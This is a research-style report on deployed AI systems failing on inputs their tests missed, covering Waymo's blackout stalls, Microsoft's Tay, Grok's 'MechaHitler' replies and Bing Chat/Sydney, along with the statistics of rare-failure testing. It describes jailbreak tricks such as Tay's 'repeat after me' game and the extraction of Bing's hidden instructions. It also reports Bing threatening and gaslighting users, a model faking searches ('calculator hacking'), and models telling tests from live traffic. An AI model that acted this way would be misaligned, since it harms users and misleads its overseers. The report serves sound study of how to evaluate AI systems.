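# Deployed AI failures triggered by inputs absent from pre-release testing

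## How a system can pass its tests and fail in use

AI companies test their systems before release, but some systems still fail in public on inputs that the tests did not include. These have included chatbots, driver-assistance features, driverless taxis and AI agents, which are models that take a series of actions with tools such as email or a browser. One of the best-known early cases is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, which users soon pushed into posting abuse. The consequences of such failures have ranged from embarrassment to deaths.

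A fairly mild but odd failure occurred in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power outage hit nearly a third of the city and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car can also request confirmation from a remote worker, who advises the car but does not drive it, and it then waits for the reply. This worked for about five hours. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that at around 5 p.m. requests climbed well above their usual volume, replies slowed down, and some cars sat at dark intersections waiting for them. The company suspended its service about 55 minutes later. Between noon and 11 p.m. its fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, though some of those had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

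In its reply to the regulator, San Francisco reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold at least once.

Waymo's cars could handle dark traffic signals, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that same day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). A single car would very likely have passed a test at a single dark signal, however often Waymo repeated it. But in the city, hundreds of cars met dark signals within the same few hours, and they all relied on one pool of human assistants. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software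 did not seem to be at fault and called the episode an "operational management failure". That is fair if "the system" means the car. However, passengers and fire crews deal with the whole service, including its remote staff, and that service failed at something it had handled on a smaller scale.

### What counts as an input, and how inputs shift

An *input* is anything that reaches a system and can change what it does, such as a message, the whole conversation so far, a road scene, a web page, or a tool's output. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as the data or prompt that someone submits to the system.

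In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to forecast how often a model would misbehave once it was public. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the live rate was 35.2. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the test environment and the live one, rather than from the users' messages.

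An *input shift* is a difference between the inputs a maker tested a system on and the inputs it receives in use. The *triggering input* is the input that set off a failure. The *failure class* is all the inputs that would set off the same failure for the same reason. In San Francisco, the triggering input was the evening's surge of dark traffic signals, but the failure class includes anything that would make a large part of the fleet request help at once, as an earthquake probably would. Koopman made roughly this point in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

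Inputs in use can depart from the tested ones in at least seven ways, and a single incident often involves several:

- The input is of a new kind. A chatbot gains a connector to some outside service, and documents of a sort that no test contained start to appear in its conversations.
- A familiar kind arrives in new proportions, as the dark signals did.
- Familiar inputs combine, or follow one another, in a new way. A coding agent may cope with a hard request and with a dropped connection, and still go wrong when the connection drops halfway through the hard request.
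- The input is longer. A benchmark question usually takes one reply, while a single task for an agent can involve hundreds of tool calls, each of which adds its result to the input.
- Hostile users pick inputs because they cause failures. Putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training.
- The system's own earlier outputs shape what it meets next. A chatbot's replies become part of the conversation that it processes before the next reply, and Waymo's stalled cars added to the congestion around other Waymo cars.
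- The maker rules an input out on paper and leaves it possible in practice. A manual may restrict a driver-assistance feature to highways, as part of its "operational design domain" (the conditions for which its makers designed it), while the car lets the driver switch it on anywhere.

### Rare inputs and large numbers

Tests can miss rare inputs even when users behave the same way before and after release. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 contains an input that always causes a failure, and that the maker tests the system on 10,000 conversations from the same stream. The probability that none of them contains the input is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.905, and in that case the maker sees a perfect score. A service with a million conversations a day will receive the input about ten times a day. The expected number of failures is the number of conversations multiplied by the failure rate.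 *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same calculation to convert test results into risk in use.

Larger test sets reduce the chance of missing a rare input, but only slowly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 100,000 test conversations still leave a 37 percent chance of missing an input that occurs about once in 100,000 conversations. Getting that chance below 5 percent takes nearly 300,000. Typical test sets are much smaller, with hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

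A system can also pass its tests even when they include the triggering input. A language model's output is partly random, so the same message may cause a failure on some runs but not others. If the input in the example caused a failure only one time in ten, a test of 10,000 conversations would have a 99 percent chance of showing no failure, and the service would still fail about once a day.

Jones and colleagues used this randomness to forecast risk in deployment. They estimated p, the probability that each test query would fail, rather than recording only whether it failed, and concentrated on the ten queries with the highest p. For the worst queries, −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so a line fitted to a small test can be extended to a much larger deployment. From 900 queries they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse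 forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is a real advance on the problem of scale, but the method assumes that test and deployed queries come from the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, so it offers little protection against an input shift.

The OpenAI simulation instead makes the test conversations as much like live ones as possible. It covered about 1.3 million conversations, and an audit of the simulated replies would have revealed calculator hacking, a fairly common fault, before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Williams and colleagues concede that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of a miss is about 90 percent, as in the example above, which has the same ratio.

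### What a clean result establishes

The same arithmetic can turn a test with no failures into an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this 95 percent upper bound the rule of three.

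The rule is familiar in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note in the BMJ, was a reminder to surgeons who claimed series of operations without a death.

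Testing 10,000 conversations without a failure puts the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. A service with a million conversations a day could still have up to about 300 failures daily.

Tests of ordinary size are good at finding common failures, and Kaur argues against people who consider them worthless. If a failure occurs in one percent of trials, a test with 299 independent prompts has less than a 5 percent chance of missing it, and most public safety benchmarks are larger than that. Such tests are worse at finding rare failures, and tests of AI systems often don't meet two conditions that the rule of three requires.

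One condition is that the test prompts are independent. People tend to write prompts in families, as variations on a template, and a model that passes one member of a family will usually pass the rest. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 10,000 prompts provide roughly as much information as 2,900 independent ones. The problem is worse when human testers adapt each attempt to the last one, because a hundred such attempts amount to one trial.

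The other condition is that the inputs in use come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the test inputs. Without it, the bound does not apply to use. Suppose a system fails only on one kind of input, which the test almost never samples but users submit all the time. The system could then pass every test and still fail in nearly every live conversation, and increasing n would not rule this out.

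Kaur found some evidence that test prompts differ from real use by comparing two well-known sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the real queries came from ordinary use, and prompts that imitate attackers should differ from those. It is unknown how well the test prompts match real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with.

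Tests also differ from real use in ways a model can detect. When Williams and colleagues had a model sort transcripts into tests and live traffic, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of the traditional test transcripts as tests, and 5.4 percent of the live ones. A model that picks up on such cues may behave differently under test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that changing the response format can also shift measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Some parts of the input are also hard to test safely. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), written by the developers of a customer-service agent, is unusually specific about what its tests left out. The developers replaced any tool that could change real records with a stand-in, which left slow responses, stored data and side effects untested.

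### What outsiders can know about the tests

Some public failures of AI systems fall outside the scope of this report. In some cases, tests revealed the defect and the maker released the system anyway, a decision about risk that more testing would not have changed. In others, the system does what its maker intended and people dislike it. For example, Waymo built its cars to wait for confirmation at a dark traffic signal, even though a single car that pauses there may annoy the driver behind it.

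Sorting cases this way requires some knowledge of what the tests contained, and makers seldom publish their test sets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. Most reported a wide range of tests, but often said little about their methods and gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the fall is hard to interpret because the scoring criteria and the set of companies changed. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures about leading models and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

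The claim that an input was absent from testing is often an inference from a company's later statements, the fix it chose or a regulator's files. In the blackout, a typical case, Waymo said that its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had been effective in smaller outages. Afterward the company added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. It seems reasonable to infer that nobody had tested the procedure against a citywide outage with a fleet of the current size, but Waymo has not said so. A company also has reason to call an input unprecedented ("a novel challenge", in Waymo's filing), while its critics will find the same input obvious in hindsight.

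To separate evidence from inference in any such case, it helps to ask what the maker tested, what inputs the system met in use, how it failed, and what people knew beforehand. For the blackout, the inputs and the failure mechanism are well documented, largely because Waymo answered a regulator's questions in a formal filing. There is little information about what Waymo had tested. The company knew about dark traffic signals and had been through smaller outages, but it did not tell the regulator whether anyone had worked out how many requests a full fleet would send at once.

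## Microsoft's Tay and coordinated users, 2016

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter and a few messaging apps on March 23, 2016. It was meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. The company withdrew it within a day, after it had posted messages praising Hitler, denying the Holocaust and abusing women. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, published an apology on the company's blog, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), which briefly described how Microsoft had tested Tay.

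Lee wrote that the developers had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". They were confident partly because of XiaoIce, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that some 40 million people in China were using. They put Tay on Twitter to reach many new users, and expected it to improve by talking to them. According to Lee, the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but made a "critical oversight" about one specific attack, which a coordinated group carried out in the first 24 hours.

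The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported that Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets. Tay was active for roughly 16 hours, so it averaged about 100 tweets a minute.

A week later Tay briefly came back online. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) describes it posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. It seemed to be caught in a loop, replying to itself and several other accounts. Microsoft said it had activated Tay by accident during testing. Microsoft later released a different chatbot, Zo.

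### Echoed tweets and composed tweets

The best-documented trick was a game in which a user told Tay to "repeat after me" and it posted whatever came next. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reproduced an exchange in which a user tried to draw an antisemitic remark out of Tay, and Tay declined to comment on such issues. The user then started the repeating game and got Tay to post the remark. In another game, Tay circled a face in a photo and posted a message over it, and it did the same with a photo of Hitler.

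Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity. Sinders (2016) wrote in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* that Tay also had prepared replies about Eric Garner, a Black man who died after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold in 2014. It had none about rape, domestic violence or Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. The filtering seems to have worked topic by topic, and users could get around it by telling Tay to repeat arbitrary text.

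The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) traced the game's rapid spread to /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, where the first thread about Tay appeared on launch day.

Many of Tay's worst tweets repeated users' words, which required no learning, but Tay composed others itself. During an unremarkable conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Over about 15 hours, it also called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and posted "i love feminism now". The Verge took this to mean that Tay had no coherent ideology, which seems right.

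Later accounts often go further and say users retrained Tay. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalog of attacks on machine-learning systems, classes the case as poisoning, meaning that users corrupted the data Tay was learning from. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, which reproduces a later version of the entry, adds that attackers used the repeating game to skew Tay's dataset, after which Tay repeated the abuse to innocent users unprompted. This could well have happened, since Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. But the Threat Matrix entry cites only Lee's post and a magazine article, and Lee did not describe any such mechanism.

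Tay's composed remarks may also have come from the public data Microsoft trained it on before the launch. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* traces Tay's associations both to this training material and to what it encountered afterward. Asking the same questions of copies of Tay saved before the launch and after the attack could distinguish the two sources. Only Microsoft could have run that comparison, and it published no technical account of the vulnerability. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* notes that it isn't publicly known whether the repeating game was built in or learned. It is well established that Tay echoed users, but the claim that their messages retrained it is a reasonable guess that many sources report as fact.

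### What XiaoIce's record could show

XiaoIce had been running since 2014. Millions of people enjoyed talking to it, and it had not produced a scandal like Tay's. That record was evidence, but it is unclear how much of it applied to Twitter.

XiaoIce had already faced some of the same conditions as Tay. It had chatted publicly on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, as well as in private messages on WeChat. Its users could also be unkind. Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016) opens with a 2014 interview in which a journalist asked XiaoIce why it didn't get mad when so many people made fun of it and insulted it.

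Censorship was a larger difference. Santa Clara University's ethics center quoted Peter Bright of the technology site Ars Technica, who pointed out that nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre because censors would delete the messages. People also tend to hold back when they could lose their accounts over a post. Censorship may therefore explain part of XiaoIce's good behavior, and Twitter had nothing equivalent.

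Microsoft also told Fortune (2016) in November 2016 that it had "implemented filtering on a range of topics" for XiaoIce, after reporters found that the bot would not discuss Tiananmen or China's president. Those reports came eight months after Tay, so they don't establish what filters XiaoIce had in March. The filters didn't always work. The Chinese company Tencent pulled the bot in 2017 after it reportedly wrote "My China dream is to go to America", according to Business Insider's *Tencent removed Microsoft's Chinese AI chatbot after it posted unpatriotic messages* (2017).

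XiaoIce's developers were also measuring long-term engagement rather than resistance to abuse. Zhou, Li and Gao (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, explain that they optimized it for the expected number of conversation turns per session, and report an average of 23. A fifty-turn session would score well on that measure even if the user spent it coaxing slurs out of the chatbot. The paper came out two years after Tay, and Lee's team may have looked at other figures too, but they could not have learned from a high engagement score how XiaoIce coped with people who wanted to make it misbehave.

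Even if none of XiaoIce's 40 million users had ever caused a public scandal, that record would not bound the risk for Tay. The rule of three would put the chance that any one XiaoIce user causes a scandal below about 1 in 13 million, but Tay's attackers were neither independent of one another nor drawn from the same population. Many of them had come to Twitter to corrupt the bot. They also shared what they found, so a trick that only one user in a million would discover alone could become a common input within hours. User studies probably missed this risk too, because participants in a company's study have little reason to embarrass it and usually cannot pool their discoveries.

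Tay's learning also made it harder to test. Microsoft said at the launch that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people, as Fortune (2016) reported, and would improve with use. A pre-release test covers only the system as it is at the time. If users' messages can change how it replies to later users, its makers also have to test how it could change. XiaoIce's record could not show this for Tay, which was a different bot with different users.

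### Microsoft's defense and the critics

Lee took full responsibility but defended experimenting in public. Lee wrote that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people" and that nobody can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, so developers have to iterate with many people, often in public forums.

Critics answered that same week that this misuse had been easy to predict. Sinders, who tested and designed chatbot software professionally, called it a gross oversight to assume users would be polite, especially on Twitter, with its history of harassment. The game developer Zoe Quinn, a frequent target of Gamergate, posted an insult that another user had prompted Tay to tweet. Quinn complained that designers who don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people have failed (The Washington Post, *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial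 AI bot, into a genocidal maniac*, 2016). Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, pointed to a precedent from a year earlier, when outsiders got a Coca-Cola bot to post lines from *Mein Kampf*.

The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson was milder in *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016). She wrote that Microsoft "certainly should have known better", since the state of the art was higher, but gave it credit for taking responsibility for the mistake.

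The critics have the stronger argument, though Sinders slightly overstates it. Microsoft wrote filters and special replies for sensitive topics, so it had not assumed that everyone would be polite. Lee is also right that some misuse is only discovered after public release. But a tester trying to make Tay say something vile would quite likely have tried the repeating game in the first hour, and Lee's description of the stress tests suggests that they had a different aim.

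Microsoft could also have been more cautious while still learning from public use. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar suggested a blacklist of terms, a narrower range of replies or manual moderation. Nobody could have moderated 100 tweets a minute by hand, so manual moderation would have meant slowing Tay down or limiting who could talk to it. The experiment would have been less exciting but still possible.

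### Grok on the same platform, July 2025

Nine years later, another chatbot praised Hitler on the same site, by then renamed X. The company xAI runs a Grok account there that replies when users tag it in a post. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted a stream of antisemitic replies and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) explicitly compared Grok with Tay.

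xAI published a more detailed explanation than Microsoft had. It said that it tests each new language model alone, then connects it to the Grok account and tests the whole system, including attempts to provoke bad behavior. Those tests cover the account's standing instructions "against the distribution of personas on X". This is close to what Tay's critics had asked for, because it takes account of who is actually on the platform.

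However, the system that ran differed slightly from the one xAI had tested. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code upstream of the Grok account added a set of old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and switched off the account's replies at about 3:13 p.m., after some 16 hours. They then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and blamed three lines. These were instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post being answered, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With these lines in place, Grok gave more weight to matching earlier posts in a thread than to refusing, so it produced hateful replies in hateful threads.

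Like Tay, Grok took in posts from a public feed and produced abuse under the company's name. Extremist posts were already present on X, but by xAI's account, a change it had made to Grok's instructions left Grok susceptible to them in July 2025. The instructions are also an input, and xAI had apparently not tested them in combination with such posts. xAI said the problem was independent of the underlying language model, so its explanation does not depend on users having retrained the model.

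That explanation is probably incomplete. Ha (2025), in *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'*, reported on replies of that kind on July 6, the day before the update. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, noted that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This deliberate change in the same direction makes it harder to blame everything on stray old code. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) observed that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, which is hard to explain if the bot merely echoed its users.

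After deleting the added instructions, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies to confirm that the fix worked. The episode then caused another failure, in Grok 4, the company's newest model. Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the web when users asked for one. xAI said those searches had picked up a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on July 15 (Willison, 2025).

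## Bing Chat in long conversations, 2023

Microsoft's next widely reported chatbot failure came seven years after Tay, in a system it had tested much more thoroughly. On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a waiting list and a plan to admit millions of people within weeks (Microsoft, 2023). The preview included Bing Chat, a chatbot that combined web searches with an early version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or said it loved them. On February 17, Microsoft began limiting conversations to five turns, each consisting of a question and a reply.

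Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the product's safety work, describes a good deal of red-team testing before the launch, meaning that testers deliberately tried to get harmful output from the system. Microsoft and OpenAI began by testing the model on its own in the late summer of 2022. A team of specialists then ran many rounds of tests on Bing itself, and other testers looked for weaknesses without acting as attackers. For Tay, Microsoft had described only stress tests meant to make the bot pleasant to talk to.

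### Three conversations

Simon Willison (2023), in *Bing*, collected several early examples. In one, a Reddit user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing Chat said the film was not out yet because its release date was December 16, 2022. The user asked for the date, and Bing Chat correctly gave February 12, 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, it changed the year to 2022 and later suggested the user's phone might have a virus. By the eighth user message in Willison's account, it was complaining that the user was wasting its time. At the end it offered the user a button to admit being wrong and apologize. Willison had only screenshots, but thought them genuine because they matched other people's reports.

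In the most famous conversation, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to Bing Chat for about two hours on the evening of Valentine's Day. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that the transcript runs to about 10,000 words. According to Fortune (2023), Bing Chat told Roose that people had asked it for jokes about religious and ethnic groups and that it had refused. Roose then asked whether it had a "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a person. Bing Chat later told Roose repeatedly that it loved him and claimed that there was no love in his marriage. It seems to have followed the rule against offensive jokes throughout, but that rule didn't cover the way the conversation went wrong.

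The third conversation was very short, and Bing Chat threatened the user in response to a single question. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had posed as an OpenAI developer to get Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions, and had tweeted about it. He later asked what it knew about him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more to it than not harming him. Bing Chat searched the web for his name and for "Bing Chat", and its reply mentioned the tweets. It called him a "potential threat to my integrity and safety", put its rules first, and threatened to report any further hacking to the authorities.

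### Microsoft's explanation

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a February 15 blog post about the first week, Microsoft reported that 71 percent of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. However, in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested that this happened because a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Microsoft thought most users would never see this, because it took "a lot of prompting". It also mentioned that people were using the chat for "social entertainment", which it "didn't fully envision".

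Microsoft wrote in a February 21 follow-up, *The new Bing and Edge*, that such long and intricate sessions "are not something we would typically find with internal testing". Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, gave a similar account on Twitter. His team had concentrated on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI), and this "angle of attack" came as "a genuine surprise", according to tweets that a reader copied into the comments on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry.

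Long conversations were unusual but not rare. Microsoft said that about 1 percent of chat conversations had 50 or more messages, and a spokesperson also told Fortune (2023) that 90 percent had fewer than 15. Microsoft did not explain whether a "message" included Bing's replies, so the share of conversations with 15 or more questions was between 1 and 10 percent. A random sample of 300 real conversations would very probably have included one with 50 or more messages. Microsoft's internal tests therefore missed long conversations because testers used the chatbot differently from the public, not because there were too few tests.

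Microsoft also had good reason to expect such conversations. XiaoIce's sessions had averaged 23 turns. In a late 2016 article about its chatbots, Microsoft reported that more than 5,000 people had talked for over an hour with Zo, the bot it released after Tay. The longest conversation lasted 1,229 turns and nearly ten hours. Bing could write poems and stories, and its hidden instructions, in the version von Hagen obtained, told it to be "entertaining and engaging". Its developers may have assumed that people would ask a few questions and leave, because Bing was a search engine and the earlier bots were companions for idle chat, but that would have been an odd assumption given Bing's abilities and instructions.

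### How length changes the input

A language model produces a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from all the text it has received. Bing sent its model the hidden instructions, the top search results, the user's latest message and the recent conversation, including the model's own replies. By the fifteenth question, the input could contain fourteen earlier questions and their answers, which is presumably what Microsoft meant by confusion about which question to answer.

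The model therefore uses each reply to predict what kind of text comes next. An essay in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, compares this to improvised theater, where actors accept whatever their partner says and build on it. The *Avatar* conversation followed this pattern. Once the model had written that the film was not out yet, its later replies kept to that claim and changed the year to fit it. A few turns later the conversation had become an argument, which made more arguing the most likely continuation.

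Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a reply goes wrong with probability a = 0.001 if all earlier replies were normal, and with probability b = 0.5 after the first bad one. When a is small, a conversation of n turns contains on average about a[n + bn(n − 1)/2] bad replies, so in long conversations the number grows roughly with the square of the length. Five turns give 0.01 bad replies and 50 turns give about 0.65, roughly 65 times as many. Ten separate five-turn conversations would contain only 0.1 in total, because each starts with a clean input.

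In its February 17 post *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns per session and 50 per day, and told users that the context had to be cleared after each session "so the model won't get confused". Users disliked the cap. Microsoft raised it to 6 turns per session and 60 per day on February 21. Digital Trends (2023) reported a daily limit of 100 from February 24, then 10 turns per session and 120 per day from March 8. The limits later rose to 15 and 150, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, and to 30 and 300 on June 1, according to the same site's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

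Long conversations may also have weakened the influence of Bing's hidden instructions, a possibility Microsoft did not mention. The instructions that von Hagen obtained run to several hundred words. They make up much of the input in a short chat, but they would be less than a tenth of it in a conversation as long as Roose's, if Bing sent the whole conversation to the model. Microsoft published nothing that would test this explanation.

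### Searches that returned news about Bing

Bing Chat could also receive a lot of unfamiliar text in a very short conversation. In Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, head of search Jordi Ribas describes a component that turns a user's message into a series of search queries and passes the results to the model. Microsoft calls this "grounding" and uses it to make answers more accurate and up to date.

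After the launch, some of the pages Bing Chat found were about itself. When it answered von Hagen's question, it found tweets about the leaked instructions. NDTV reported that when the news agency AFP asked about a report that the chatbot was making wild claims, such as that Microsoft spied on its employees, the chatbot called the report a "smear campaign against me and Microsoft". *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such incidents, describes a user who asked the chatbot to read an article about tricking it into revealing its instructions. It replied that it was immune to such attacks, although several people had already carried them out.

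No test before the launch could have included these pages, because nobody had written them yet. But testers could have written substitutes, such as a hostile review of Bing Chat or a tweet by someone who claimed to have hacked it. The problem also grew as users published their strange conversations, which later searches could then find. Two years later, Grok 4's searches picked up a meme about Grok in much the same way.

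### Length, provocation, training and instructions

Length alone cannot explain what happened. Von Hagen received a threat after asking one question. Another user in Willison's collection asked Bing Chat to recall their previous conversation, which it could not do, and by the user's fourth message it wrote that it felt "sad and scared". The five-turn cap would not have prevented either reply. ChatGPT conversations could also get long, but Willison noted that ChatGPT had produced nothing like the same range of strange replies, though it had been public since the end of November and had an enormous number of users. By June Microsoft was allowing 30 turns, twice the length at which it had said the trouble began, so it must have believed that something besides length had changed. Its release notes from the weeks after the cap say that it had separately improved behaviors that made some replies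 "appear defensive or adversarial".

Provocation explains more of these responses. Roose asked about a shadow self, and von Hagen's question all but forced the chatbot to choose between its rules and his safety. A year later the chatbot, by then called Copilot, told a user who reported having PTSD that it didn't "care if you live or die". Microsoft said that users had deliberately tried to fool Copilot into such responses, according to Fortune (2024). But the person who asked about *Avatar* wanted to see the film and did nothing more provocative than correct the chatbot about the date. Even if that counts as provocation, the makers of a search engine have to expect users to correct it often.

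Willison suspected that Bing's behavior came from its training. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's replies and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Bing's long list of hidden instructions suggested to Willison that Microsoft had tried to get the same result by describing good behavior in writing. Later press accounts disagree on whether the model had also received training from human feedback. In GBH (2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raised a different possibility, that the model had learned from dark corners of the internet. That could explain where the hostile language came from, but it doesn't explain as well why ChatGPT, which presumably learned from similar text, was so much milder.

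The hidden instructions clearly shaped at least one reply. The leaked version ends by describing the rules as "confidential and permanent", and the chatbot's answer to von Hagen used the same words. The answer also listed the same options for handling a harmful request, including adding a disclaimer or doing a similar but harmless task. The instructions were supposed to keep the chatbot polite and discreet, but when a user who had leaked them asked what mattered most, it used them in a threat. They do less to explain the declarations of love, since the leaked text contains nothing close to a request for them.

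The best explanation for all these cases is that Microsoft released a model whose training had not made its tone reliably even, so its replies could become hostile or maudlin when enough of its input encouraged that tone. A long conversation could supply such input, but a search result or a pointed question could do so faster. Microsoft could have tested this explanation by measuring how often replies went wrong at each turn, separately for chats with and without searches about Bing, but it published no such figures.

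### The trials in India

Bing Chat had also been through a long public trial under the code name Sydney. Parakhin tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". However, on November 23, 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India had complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot. The forum has since gone offline, but Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, links to an archived copy.

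The user, who posted as Deepa Gupta, had told the chatbot that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was better than it. According to The Decoder, the chatbot became rude, and when Gupta threatened to report it to Microsoft, it answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed". *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) describes a second user on the forum who wanted the bot removed or completely fixed. The support agent who replied did not seem to know what the complaint was about and asked whether it was a Bing issue.

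The replies were very probably authentic, though Fortune (2023) could not confirm this. Gupta posted them a week before ChatGPT came out, when hardly anyone outside the trials had heard of Sydney, and they closely resemble the replies other users received in February. Parakhin later acknowledged that the team had missed some cases.

The Decoder concluded that Microsoft knew about the chatbot's quirks and launched it anyway, but a complaint that baffled a support agent is poor evidence of what the developers knew. The complaint does show that Parakhin's year without complaints was weak evidence that the chatbot behaved well, because Microsoft apparently had no reliable way to get a forum post in India to the people judging the trial.

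How much the trial could have predicted depends on which model Gupta was talking to. In 2023 Microsoft told Matsakis that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models", which suggests that the trial used a much older model than the new Bing did. But Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), citing an investigation by The New Yorker, says that Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the Indian tests and has since confirmed that it did test GPT-4 on Bing there. The New Yorker dated those tests to 2022. They went ahead without clearance from the safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to review such releases. The Wall Street Journal had also reported this, according to Windows Central.

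Given its date, Gupta's conversation may well have been with GPT-4, though nobody has confirmed it. If it was, Microsoft's public trial had already produced the failure in a system close to the one Microsoft later launched, and the user had done little more than compare the chatbot unfavorably to a robot. TechYes, summarizing another Wall Street Journal report, writes that OpenAI's team warned Microsoft against releasing a chatbot built on an unfinished GPT-4 too early, because reducing its inaccurate and strange replies might take time.

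## ChatGPT in emotional and extended conversations, 2025

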